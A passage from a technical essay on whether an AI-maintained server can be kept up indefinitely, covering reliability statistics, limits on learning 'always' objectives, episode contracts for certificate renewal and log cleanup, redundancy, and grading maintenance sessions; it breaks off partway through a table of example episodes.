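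This fall in confidence does not occur if the system might be fault-free, because a fault-free system is certain to pass every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence then levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where θ is the prior probability of no faults, b is the limit on the failure probability, and φ is the prior probability that successes and failures cluster. With θ = 70 per cent, b = 1 in 10,000 and φ = 5 per cent, the ceiling is about 93.3 per cent, however many tests of the same kind the system passes.

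A few isolated failures can sometimes support more confidence than none. A failure followed by a success shows that the outcomes are not completely dependent, and in some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios confidence can then grow towards 1 as successes accumulate. The company can learn something similar about its monitoring by deliberately stopping the server for a minute and checking that the snapshots record the outage.

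### When the record leaves out details

The amount of detail in the record matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. They compared an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only the number of failures.

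As long as there are no failures, both assessors need equally long runs. After one failure, the assessor who knows its type can need many more successes than the other. In one case, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. The assessor who knows the type then needs about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the other assessor calculates. A good monitor might almost never make that type of mistake, in which case a single example is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The calculation without types cannot take this into account. If the assessor who knows the type also has no lower limit on the probability of each type, no number of successes restores the confidence.

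If the company records only that the server was "down", and not why, it may therefore conclude too soon that the server is as reliable as it was before, even if its calculations are cautious.

### When the system changes

A run without failure is evidence about the system that produced it. Salako and Muhammad warn that their 2026 results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment. Butler and Finelli argued that systems whose failure probability varies with time need even more testing, because testers must estimate a separate probability for each point in time.

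After a failure, testers can fix the fault, discard the earlier record and start counting again from zero, or they can keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that the second approach is more conservative. With the uniform prior from the earlier example, one failure then raises the required number of demands from 4,602 to 9,229.

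Older evidence can still support a changed system if there is reason to think the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles that move to a new setting. The calculation assumes 90 per cent prior confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one, partly because difficult scenarios are less common there. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, worst-case confidence is 84.4 per cent without any earlier record. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 per cent. More old evidence beyond that has almost no effect, because the remaining doubt is about the priors, including the belief that the two settings are comparable.

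### Widening use in stages

An aircraft type may make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, but Rushby and colleagues estimate that it may have only about 1,000 test flights before certification. That record is far too short to support a lifetime prediction. They argue that the evidence at certification only has to cover something like the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are in service. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support another six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Bishop and colleagues developed this method, called *confidence bootstrapping*, for self-driving cars in 2022. At each stage, they use a lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over a finite "confidence horizon".

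It works because the worst-case bound depends mainly on how long the next stage is compared with the record so far. If the assessor gives a probability f that the system is fault-free and claims to know nothing else, the chance of surviving the same number of further uses is at least 2√f/(1 + √f). This formula follows from Strigini and Povyakalo's case when the record is long. The table shows this bound and the bounds for other lengths of the next stage when f = 90 per cent.

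| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| one tenth of the record | 99.6% |
| as long as the record | 97.4% |
| ten times the record | 92.7% |
| unlimited | 90.0% |

Under the flat prior, the chance of another run of the same length without failure was only 50 per cent. The increase to 97.4 per cent comes entirely from the belief that the software probably has no faults. A manufacturer that starts with 1,000 test flights and doubles the total at each stage passes 100 million after 17 stages.

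Before the first passenger flight, the assessor still gives a 10 per cent probability to the software having a fault, but the stages can reduce how many people it affects. If the fault causes frequent failures, it will probably be found while the fleet is small. A very rare fault may appear only when thousands of aircraft are flying, so the approach still needs a high initial value of f. Each stage also needs somebody who can stop the expansion after a failure, because the earlier predictions relied on the probability that the software had no faults, and a failure rules that out.

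With weekly changes, no version of the company's server builds up more than a week's record. Under the flat prior, a week without failure gives even odds of surviving one more week. To rely on last year's record, the company needs separate evidence that the weekly changes do no harm.

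## Why finite experience cannot guarantee a policy that maintains forever

A long run without failure is evidence about a system that stays the same, but the company's AI system also has to choose what to do to the server each Monday. The AI system could learn from experience which choices keep the server up. But for a requirement like G up, no fixed amount of experience can guarantee in every possible environment that it has learned a good way to act.

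### What a learning guarantee promises

Researchers usually describe such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. In a given process, each policy satisfies a temporal-logic requirement with some probability, and an optimal policy makes that probability as high as possible.

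In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm starts without the transition probabilities and has to try actions and observe the results. Any algorithm can draw unrepresentative samples, so the usual standard is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the requirement is within ε of the best possible. Suppose the best policy keeps the server up forever with probability 90 per cent, and the user sets ε to 10 per cent and δ to 5 per cent. The algorithm must then have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a policy that keeps the server up forever with probability 80 per cent or more.

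The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. The guarantee must also hold in every environment, so the algorithm cannot rely on a prior belief that some environments are unlikely.

### Two servers that look the same

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses two environments to show why this standard cannot be met for "always". Applied to the server, the example has two update routines, A and B. Running either one usually changes nothing. With the same small probability p, the good routine puts the server into a permanently sound state h, and the bad routine puts it into a permanently ruined state q. The good routine is A in environment 1 and B in environment 2. The requirement is never to reach q.

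Always running the good routine satisfies the requirement with probability 1, and always running the other satisfies it with probability 0. The algorithm has to work out which is which:

1. In N trials, the probability of seeing at least one change to h or q is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.
2. If the algorithm sees no change, its data are equally likely in both environments, so it cannot adapt its policy to the right one.
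3. Under any policy the server eventually reaches h or q. The routine that causes this leads to h in one environment and to q in the other, so the policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1. For any ε below one half, the policy can therefore be near-optimal in at most one of them.
4. So in at least one environment, the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.00001, the chance of seeing any change is at most 0.995 per cent. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the record contains 1,000 updates with no change, and the choice between A and B is no better than a random guess.

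To reduce the failure probability to δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p). For δ = 5 per cent, that is about 230,000 trials, or 4,400 years of weekly updates. If p is ten times smaller, the algorithm needs ten times as many trials. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily close to zero, no number of trials chosen in advance is enough.

### The theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if its truth can always be determined from the first n states, for some fixed n. "The server is up in each of the next ten states" is therefore learnable, but G up, F backup and G F up are not.

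For the learnable formulas, they turn the requirement into a reward given at the end of a fixed number of steps, a problem that already had a PAC algorithm. For every other formula, they show how to label the states of the two environments so that learning to satisfy the formula would also solve the problem of A and B. If a formula is not a guarantee property, some trace that satisfies it ends in a repeating loop, and after any number of repetitions the trace could still turn into one that violates the formula. For G up, the trace repeats "up", and a "down" at any point would violate the formula. If a formula is not a safety property, some trace violates it even though every finite prefix of that trace could still be extended to satisfy it.

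The result holds even for an algorithm that can try any action in any state any number of times. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem concerns learning a near-optimal policy without assumptions about the environment. It does not apply to checking a given policy in a known environment, where a model checker can compute the probability of success without any samples.

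In an unknown environment, however, finite experience may not be enough to check a single policy. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps tossing a coin and wants to know the probability of eventually getting heads. That probability is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and they cannot tell which from any finite series of tails.

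The theorem does not imply that learning fails, either. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2^k, and it sets ε and δ to 1/2^k. Eventually the assumption is true, and ε is smaller than the gap between the optimal policies and the next best. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability one, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

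The algorithm does not indicate when this point has come. With p = 0.00001 in the example of A and B, the assumption first becomes true in stage 17, but only someone who already knows p can calculate this. The claim "From some stage on, the policy is always optimal" has the same form as F G up, which no finite record can confirm. The company could therefore have an optimal policy for decades without any guarantee that it is optimal.

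### Assuming that nothing is too rare

A guarantee becomes possible if the company knows a lower bound on the probability of anything that can happen. Suppose every possible result of an update has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. After about 300,000 uneventful trials of one routine, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of ruin falls below 1 in 100,000, so the only value left is zero. Without the assumption, the same trials would show only that ruin is at most very rare.

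Kueffner and colleagues point out that knowing which transitions are possible is also enough, even without knowing their probabilities. In the example of A and B, trials are then unnecessary, because a routine that cannot lead to q is safe at any value of p. Palasamudram and colleagues note more generally that whether some policy can satisfy a requirement with probability one depends only on which transitions are possible. An inductive invariant also relies on knowing which transitions are possible.

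Which assumption is easier to defend depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where scientists typically know bounds on the rates. For a server, nobody can say how improbable the rarest hardware fault is, but an engineer can read an update script and list what it can change. The list may be incomplete, and one missing transition can change the probability of success from 1 to 0.

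### Assuming that the system settles down in time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the *ε-recurrence time* T. Under a fixed policy, a finite system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's T is the smallest number of steps in which the system has at least a 1 − ε probability of visiting every state in such a set twice. The environment's T is the largest T of any policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. After T steps, a run has most likely visited every state that it will keep revisiting forever.

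The algorithm takes T as an input. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state leads to certain success, so the policy that looks best also explores. It runs this policy for T steps, updates its estimates and repeats until the current policy can no longer reach a poorly tested state within T steps. The number of samples grows at most in proportion to |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

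The company would have to know T in advance, and finding T raises the same difficulty as the original problem. In the example of A and B, with ε = 5 per cent and p = 0.00001, T is about 300,000 steps. Perez and colleagues also derive a bound on T from the smallest transition probability, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. They tested the algorithm on a small grid where an agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The combined model had 12 states, and T was 19. For 12 states and the agent's 20 per cent chance of not moving, the general bound is about 22 billion steps.

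Kueffner and colleagues list this algorithm among several whose correctness proofs they reject. They object to checking a confidence interval repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough. A 95 per cent interval is reliable at one sample size fixed in advance, but someone who keeps checking will eventually reach a sample size at which it is wrong. The objection does not seem to apply here, because the algorithm estimates each action's effects from exactly k trials, with k fixed in advance. To allow repeated checking, Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, which are valid at all sample sizes at once. Their tool needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

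Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, show how much data an algorithm needs under such assumptions. Let B be a known bound on the expected time before the system enters the states it will keep revisiting. To learn to avoid permanent ruin, an algorithm needs about B/ε² samples for each action in each state. To learn to make something happen infinitely often, it needs about 1/p + B/ε², where p is a lower bound on the probabilities of certain transitions between the revisited states. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case.

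The reason given for the extra 1/p also applies to repairs. Suppose that under one option, a server has an even chance of staying up forever or being lost forever. Under the other, the server keeps going down, and each restart attempt succeeds with an unknown probability β. If β is positive, however small, every outage ends and G F up holds with probability 1, but if β is zero, the first outage is permanent. The system settles into its long-run behaviour almost at once in both cases, so a bound on B does not help, and the algorithm has to wait for a successful restart.

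### Caring less about the far future

The company could also change the objective. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that an objective that gives each infinite trace a score is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*. This means that, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H states have scores within ε of each other. An algorithm can therefore ignore everything after H and solve the remaining finite problem with little loss of accuracy. Some objectives that are not uniformly continuous are also PAC-learnable.

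A score that is 1 when a trace satisfies G up and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because two traces can agree for a million states and still have different scores. Discounted reward, the standard continuous alternative, works like a finite horizon with a gradual cutoff. The server earns 1 point for each week it is up, and a point earned i weeks from now counts γ^i, with γ below 1. The weeks after week H therefore contribute at most a share γ^H of the maximum total. With γ = 0.99, the weeks after the first 299 contribute less than 5 per cent, and those after the first ten years about half a per cent.

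With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.00001, always running the ruinous routine earns 99.9 per cent of the maximum. Since routines A and B are both near-optimal, an algorithm can meet its guarantee without any trials and still choose a policy that ruins the server with probability one. The table shows how long it takes for the difference between the routines to matter.

| Number of updates with the ruinous routine | Chance that the server is not yet ruined |
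|---|---|
| 52 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| unlimited | 0% |

A company that expects to replace the server within ten years can reasonably ignore this difference. A company whose requirement has no time limit can move γ closer to 1, but the number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 requires about a thousand times as many. Some methods find an optimal policy for the original formula once γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

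Some objectives remain unlearnable even with discounting. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes. They prove that a PAC guarantee is impossible if the objective assigns an infinite penalty to some losses. One such objective values each action by its worst possible outcome. A disaster then counts fully even if its probability is one in a billion, so the algorithm again has to distinguish that probability from zero.

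### When the first mistake is final

Most of these methods let the algorithm restart after a failure. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) uses such resets and a known minimum transition probability to bound the average shortfall of all the policies tried so far. This average tends to zero as the number of learning episodes grows. The guarantee is weaker than a PAC guarantee for one final policy, and Palasamudram and colleagues object that it still permits infinitely many suboptimal policies.

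The company can imitate resets by trying updates on copies of the server and discarding the ruined ones. With 1,000 copies tested at once, 230,000 trials take 230 rounds. The results apply to the live server only to the extent that the copies behave like it.

On the live server, no further updates can be tried after the first ruinous one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two untested actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, an algorithm cannot guarantee a good result, because it can learn which action is which only by taking one.

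Their solution is to let the algorithm ask a mentor, such as an engineer, what to do in unfamiliar situations. They assume that what the algorithm learns in one state carries over to similar states. Under this and some standard assumptions, the algorithm's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero. But the comparison is only with the mentor, and an engineer who has seen only uneventful updates knows no more about A and B than the algorithm does.

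## Chaining bounded episodes so that each one hands over a safe state

No fixed amount of experience can guarantee a policy that keeps the server up forever, but the company can divide this endless requirement into finite tasks, one for each episode, as long as every episode leaves the server in a state from which the next one can continue. A proof about a single episode and the days after it then also covers all later weeks.

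### The episode contract

Let p again be the condition that the company wants to maintain. The contract adds an *exit condition* I, which must be true when an episode ends, and a weaker *entry condition* J, which the next episode can rely on when it starts. It has two clauses:

- **Episode clause:** if an episode starts in a state satisfying J, it keeps p true throughout and ends, within its budget, in a state satisfying I.
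- **Gap clause:** from any state satisfying I, the system keeps p true by itself until the next episode starts, and J is true at that moment.

I and J differ because the server changes while nobody is working on it. For example, its disk fills up and its certificates age. If nothing relevant changes between episodes, one condition can serve as both.

Suppose the first episode starts in a state satisfying J. Then p is true from that moment on:

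1. If episode n starts in a state satisfying J, the episode clause keeps p true until the episode ends in a state satisfying I.
2. The gap clause then keeps p true until episode n + 1 starts, and J is true again.
3. By induction, every episode starts in a state satisfying J, and p is true from the start of each episode to the start of the next.
4. Episodes start a week apart, so every future moment falls between two such starts. Therefore p is always true.

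Step 4 works only if the starting times grow without limit. If the first two episodes started a week apart and each later gap between starts were half as long as the one before, infinitely many episodes would fit into two weeks, and the induction would not cover the third week.

Each clause covers only the period up to the start of the next episode, but it applies to every state that satisfies its condition. A series of successful episodes tests only the states that happened to occur. Suppose the AI system clears the server's 100 GB log disk every Monday, and the server writes up to 70 GB in a week, so an exit state with at most 30 GB of logs is safe until the next visit. The AI system leaves 20 GB after its first visit and 2 GB more after each later one. The first six exit states, from 20 to 30 GB, all pass, but the seventh has 32 GB, and the disk can overflow in the following week. The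 AI system's procedure violated the contract from the beginning, because it could start from an acceptable state and end in an unacceptable one.

### A certificate that needs renewing

Suppose the company has an AI system handle its web certificate in a separate visit every 30 days. A visit can take up to a day, and the system might not install a new certificate until the end. The condition p is "the certificate is valid".

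If a visit ends with five days left on the certificate, p is true and a grader who opens the website sees nothing wrong, but the certificate expires on day 5. The next visit starts on day 30 and may not replace the certificate until day 31, so the website could be without a valid one for 26 days. The exit condition I therefore has to be "at least 31 days left". The entry condition J is "at least 1 day left", which is just enough for a slow visit. The days left plus the days since the last visit must always total at least 31. This inductive invariant also holds between visits, and both conditions follow from it.

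| Days left at exit | Valid at exit? | If the next visit comes on time | If the company misses one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | invalid for up to 26 days | invalid for up to 56 days |
| 31 | yes | always valid | invalid for up to 30 days |
| 61 | yes | always valid | always valid |
| 90 | yes | always valid | always valid |

An exit state needs 30(k + 1) + 1 days of validity to tolerate k missed visits in a row. Tolerating two would require 91 days, one more than a new 90-day certificate has.

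This margin will soon shrink. According to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, the nonprofit's default certificates will last 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from February 2028. A 64-day certificate still allows for one missed visit if the AI system renews it at every visit. A 45-day certificate meets the 31-day condition, but a single missed visit would break the chain because covering one requires 61 days. The company could restore the margin by scheduling visits every three weeks, since covering a missed visit would then require only 2 × 21 + 1 = 43 days.

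The coming industry-wide maximum of 47 days also allows for late renewals. Wilson (2024) explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that he had raised the proposed limit from 45 to 47 days so that issuers could comfortably offer 45-day certificates. Many operators renew after two thirds of a certificate's lifetime. For a 45-day certificate, that is day 30, which leaves 15 days to retry if renewal fails.

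How useful those days are depends on how often someone tries to renew the certificate. Certbot, a program developed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), renews certificates automatically. According to EFF, version 4.0 renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is shorter than ten days. If Certbot runs once a day, it has about 30 chances to renew a 90-day certificate before it expires, whereas the company's monthly visit allows one. Monthly visits alone cannot maintain the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt lists as an option in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The AI system could instead install Certbot and use its visits to check that the program still works. The exit condition would then include "the automatic renewal works", which is harder to check than a date.

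### Hoare triples

The episode clause resembles a *Hoare triple*, a notation Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving programs correct. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare's rule for loops also works by induction. If one pass through a loop always preserves a condition, so does any number of passes.

An episode that satisfies {J} episode {I} can still violate the contract in two ways. It could take the website offline for an hour and restore it before the end, because a triple does not restrict the states in between. It could also run forever, because an ordinary triple covers only programs that finish. A proof of *total correctness* also shows that the program finishes, which the company needs because the next episode depends on it.

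### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers use a similar idea to build large systems out of components. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a component as meeting the contract if G holds whenever A does. For the AI system, A is that the episode starts in a state satisfying J, and G is that p stays true and I is true at the end.

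The definition also allows one contract to replace another when the new one assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. For example, a new AI system that finishes within an hour can start from a certificate with only an hour of validity left. If it still leaves 31 days of validity, the company can use it in the old chain without a new proof of the gap clause.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply such contracts to the sessions of language-model agents. In their example, an agent may issue refunds only up to an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorisation data. At the end of a session, their program reports whether the assumption failed, the agent violated its guarantee, or neither. The distinction matters for blame, because if a visit starts ten days late and the certificate has already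 expired, p has failed but the AI system has not violated its contract. Xiao and colleagues check each session separately and describe their work as only a first step towards combining contracts, so the company would still have to prove the gap clause itself.

The AI system relies on the state that the server reaches during the gap, and the server relies on the state that the AI system leaves. The argument is sound rather than circular because each side relies only on what the other did earlier. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses the same ordering for subsystems that affect each other continuously. Its proof assumes that all guarantees hold during one short time window and shows that they also hold during the next.

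### Viability and recurrence

*Viability theory*, a branch of mathematics that began in 1976, studies systems that must stay within certain limits. Its central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within the limits forever. If a certificate has five days left immediately after a visit, the system is within the limits but outside the kernel, because nobody will act before the certificate expires.

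For a finite model, a program can compute the kernel by starting with all states that satisfy p. It then repeatedly removes every state in which each available action may lead out of the remaining set, until there are no more states to remove. Every exit state that satisfies a workable I must be in the kernel, but this is not enough, because in some kernel states only an expert could keep the server safe, and the contract requires that this particular AI system can.

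Control engineers have recently studied a looser requirement called *recurrence*, under which a system may leave a set of states if it returns within a time T. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone flying along a line where stretches with a positioning signal alternate with stretches without one. If the drone had to stay within reach of the signal, it could never leave the first stretch, but if it only has to regain the signal within T, it can cross the gaps and reach its goal.

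They prove that a controller can keep returning to a set forever exactly when, from every state in the set, it can return at least once within T. The proof joins finite stretches end to end, as the episode induction does. If infinitely many returns fit into a finite time, the system is still in the set at the limiting moment because the set includes its boundary, so the construction can start again from there.

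Recurrence alone doesn't protect p, because p might fail between two returns. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points out that if a system returns infinitely often but with no time limit, there is also no bound on how far it strays in between. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, therefore add a condition like the gap clause. A system that always returns to a set within time τ stays safe forever if it cannot get from the set to an unsafe state within τ. But their formal definition is too weak for this result. It excludes only states from which every control leads to the unsafe region, so a system could leave the set, pass through the unsafe region and still return on time. Their proof needs the stronger condition that no control can take the system from the set to the unsafe region within τ.

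Van Wijk and colleagues' design also suggests a way to enforce the episode clause. The drone follows its normal controller until a simple backup controller has just enough time left to bring it back. The company could likewise let the AI system work freely for most of its two hours and reserve the last 15 minutes for a tested recovery routine, which runs if I is not yet true. The routine can't simply undo the AI system's changes, because that would restore the state at the start of the episode, which satisfies J but perhaps not I. For example, if the certificate had one day left at the start, the routine would have to renew it.

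### What the chain depends on

The induction itself is valid, so if p fails in practice, one of the premises was false. Three of them are hard to guarantee.

The next episode has to start in time, and it may not if a scheduler crashes, a password expires, or somebody forgets to pay for the AI service. "Every visit starts within 30 days of the last one" is also a claim that must hold forever, but it is easier to protect with a margin than the claim about the certificate. Even large companies seem to miss renewals. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 some customers' Outlook programs could not connect to Microsoft 365, and that the error messages suggested an expired certificate. Let's Encrypt advises operators to set up monitoring that alerts them when a renewal does not happen as expected.

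The environment also has to match the model, which in the certificate example has validity falling by one day per day. In October 2026, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, a public incident report, the certificate issuer GoDaddy found that 404,607 of its certificates did not match its own published documentation. Industry rules required it to revoke them all within five days, however long they had left. According to a second Bugzilla report, GoDaddy had revoked 170,566 by the deadline and 227,422 by the following morning. A website with 61 days left on its certificate could therefore lose it long before the next monthly visit. GoDaddy also stopped issuing certificates while it corrected the documentation, so a visit at that time could not have obtained a replacement from it. A daily check and an account with a second issuer might have helped, but more validity would not have.

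Finally, somebody has to be able to check I at the handover. A certificate's expiry date is easy to read, but a check can read the wrong certificate. If the AI system saves a new certificate to disk but the web server keeps using the old one, a check of the file passes and the website fails weeks later. A safer check connects to the website from outside, as a browser would. Other exit conditions, such as "this week's update contains no serious fault", cannot be checked directly. The company can only check something related, such as whether the update passes its tests, and accept some probability of a wrong result.

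### When each episode can fail

Since no premise is certain, the company may prefer to work with probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that episode i, or the gap after it, violates the contract, given that all earlier ones met it. (The subscript distinguishes it from the condition p.) The probability that the first n episodes all succeed is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This does not assume that episodes are independent, because each pᵢ already takes the earlier successes into account. As n grows, the product either tends to zero or approaches a positive number. It stays above zero exactly when the pᵢ have a finite sum and none of them equals 1:

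1. For any x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The product is therefore at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit.
2. If the sum is finite, then from some episode on, the remaining pᵢ add up to at most one half. The probability that any of those episodes fails is at most that sum, so with probability at least one half none of them does.
3. The earlier episodes contribute a finite number of factors. If no pᵢ equals 1, these factors are all positive, and so is the whole product.

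If every weekly episode has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the chain survives one year with probability 0.999^52, or 94.9 per cent, and ten years with probability 59.4 per cent. The probability falls to about half after 693 weeks, a little over 13 years. The table compares this constant rate with two falling rates, assuming 52 episodes a year.

| Chance of failure per episode | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | Forever |
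|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.1% | 94.9% | 59.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 94.9% | 85.9% | 76.4% | 0% |
| 0.1% in the first year, then halved every year | 94.9% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

In the second row, the failure rate tends to zero, but so slowly that the chain eventually fails with probability one, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The chain still has a 47 per cent chance of surviving for a million years, so over any horizon that matters to the company, the second row is much closer to the third than to the first.

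### Could failure rates keep falling?

The pᵢ could fall over time in two ways. First, the work itself may improve, because AI systems are becoming more capable, the company can fix each weakness it finds, and checked proofs can rule out whole classes of fault. Second, a long run of successes can justify a lower estimate even if the work stays the same. In the earlier example of software with a 90 per cent chance of having no faults, the chance that the next use fails drops from 0.01 per cent to about 0.004 per cent after 1,000 successes. If the pᵢ fall in this way, their sum is finite.

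For the chain to survive forever, though, the failure rate has to keep falling, and fires, power failures and mistakes by certificate issuers set a lower limit on it however good the AI system is. If that limit is one in a million per week, the sum of the pᵢ is infinite and the chain eventually fails, although the chance of failure reaches 50% only after about 13,000 years. The work also keeps changing, and a new version of the AI system may be better on average but still fail in a way its predecessor did not, so pᵢ could rise with each replacement before falling again.

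I therefore doubt that a guarantee can be based on a steady decline over many decades, but the company can test whether the rate stays low over the next few years.

### Redundancy and repair

Redundancy can lower the risk without improving the individual parts. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked whether something could survive forever if each copy of it faces a constant risk of destruction. In their model, each of N copies fails independently with probability μ per period, and a surviving copy replaces any that are lost. The thing is lost only if all N copies fail in the same period, which has probability μ^N.

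If two servers each have a 0.1 per cent weekly risk of failure, the chance that both fail in the same week is one in a million. The pair has a 94.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, the same as a single server's chance of surviving one year. With any fixed number of copies, the chance of survival still tends to zero over time. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that it tends to a positive value instead if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time at a high enough rate.

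The company would need very few extra servers. Suppose it runs two servers until week 500, three until week 250,000 and four until week 125 million, and continues in this pattern. It would add the fourth server after about 4,800 years. The risk of total loss is at most 0.05 per cent in the first stage, and this bound halves with each later stage. The total risk over all stages is therefore at most 0.1 per cent, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 99.9 per cent.

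These figures hold only if failures are independent, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect all copies at once to dominate in practice. If one in a hundred of a server's failures also takes down every other server, the weekly risk of total loss cannot fall below 1 in 100,000, however many servers the company buys. With two servers, that shared risk is already ten times the risk of both failing separately.

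A shared fault can remain hidden, as a large outage in November 2026 showed. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure of many Microsoft 365 gateway servers to a Windows defect that appeared only in the configuration used for its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft states that this combination would normally have been harmless, but the defect made servers unresponsive under the extra load. A spare server with the same defect offers little protection against such a failure.

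An AI system that maintains every server can itself create a shared fault by installing the same bad update on all of them on the same day. The company can reduce this risk by updating one server a week and monitoring each one before updating the next.

Extra margin at the handover provides redundancy in time. If each exit state is good for two weeks instead of one, a single failed episode does no harm as long as the next one succeeds. If each episode independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of going ten years without two failures in a row is about 99.95 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for going without any failure. This calculation assumes that a failed episode leaves the server no worse than before, and it doesn't hold if both failures have the same cause, such as an expired password.

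Repairing the server after p has failed cannot make G p true, but it still helps users. If the server fails once in 1,000 weeks on average and the next episode repairs it after half a week, it is up about 99.95 per cent of the time in the long run, even though it is certain to fail at some point. Some failures, such as the loss of the only copy of customer data, cannot be repaired. If one failure in a hundred is of this kind, the weekly risk of losing the data is 1 in 100,000, and the data survive ten years with probability 99.5 per cent and a thousand years with probability 59.5 per cent.

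## Grading one maintenance episode

The chain of episodes depends on every handover, so the company has to grade each episode. Besides reading the record, the grader can inspect the server afterwards, run tests, or wait to see whether it fails. These checks can settle claims about what the AI system did and what state it left behind, which are narrower than the claim that the server is "always up".

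### Four Mondays

For example, four sessions might run on servers like the company's, each with a 100 GB log disk. A server writes up to 70 GB of logs in a week, so the exit condition is that at most 30 GB of the disk is in use.

| Episode | Logs at start | Logs at end | What the AI system did | The following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 75 GB | 20 GB | deleted old logs and installed a security update, with a one-minute restart | 40 GB of new logs, no outage |
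| Harmless inaction | 55 GB | 55 GB | read some logs and changed nothing | 15 GB of new logs, no outage |
| Flawed repair | 60 GB | 25 GB | deleted old logs and sped up slow pages, but saved the new setting with an error in a file that the server reads only when it starts | 30 GB of new logs, no restart, no outage |
| Inherited failure | 100 GB | 22 GB | found the server down, cleared the disk and had the server running after 12 minutes | 35 GB of new logs, no outage |

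The inherited failure began a week earlier, when the previous session left 45 GB of logs. The disk filled up on Sunday night and the server went down.

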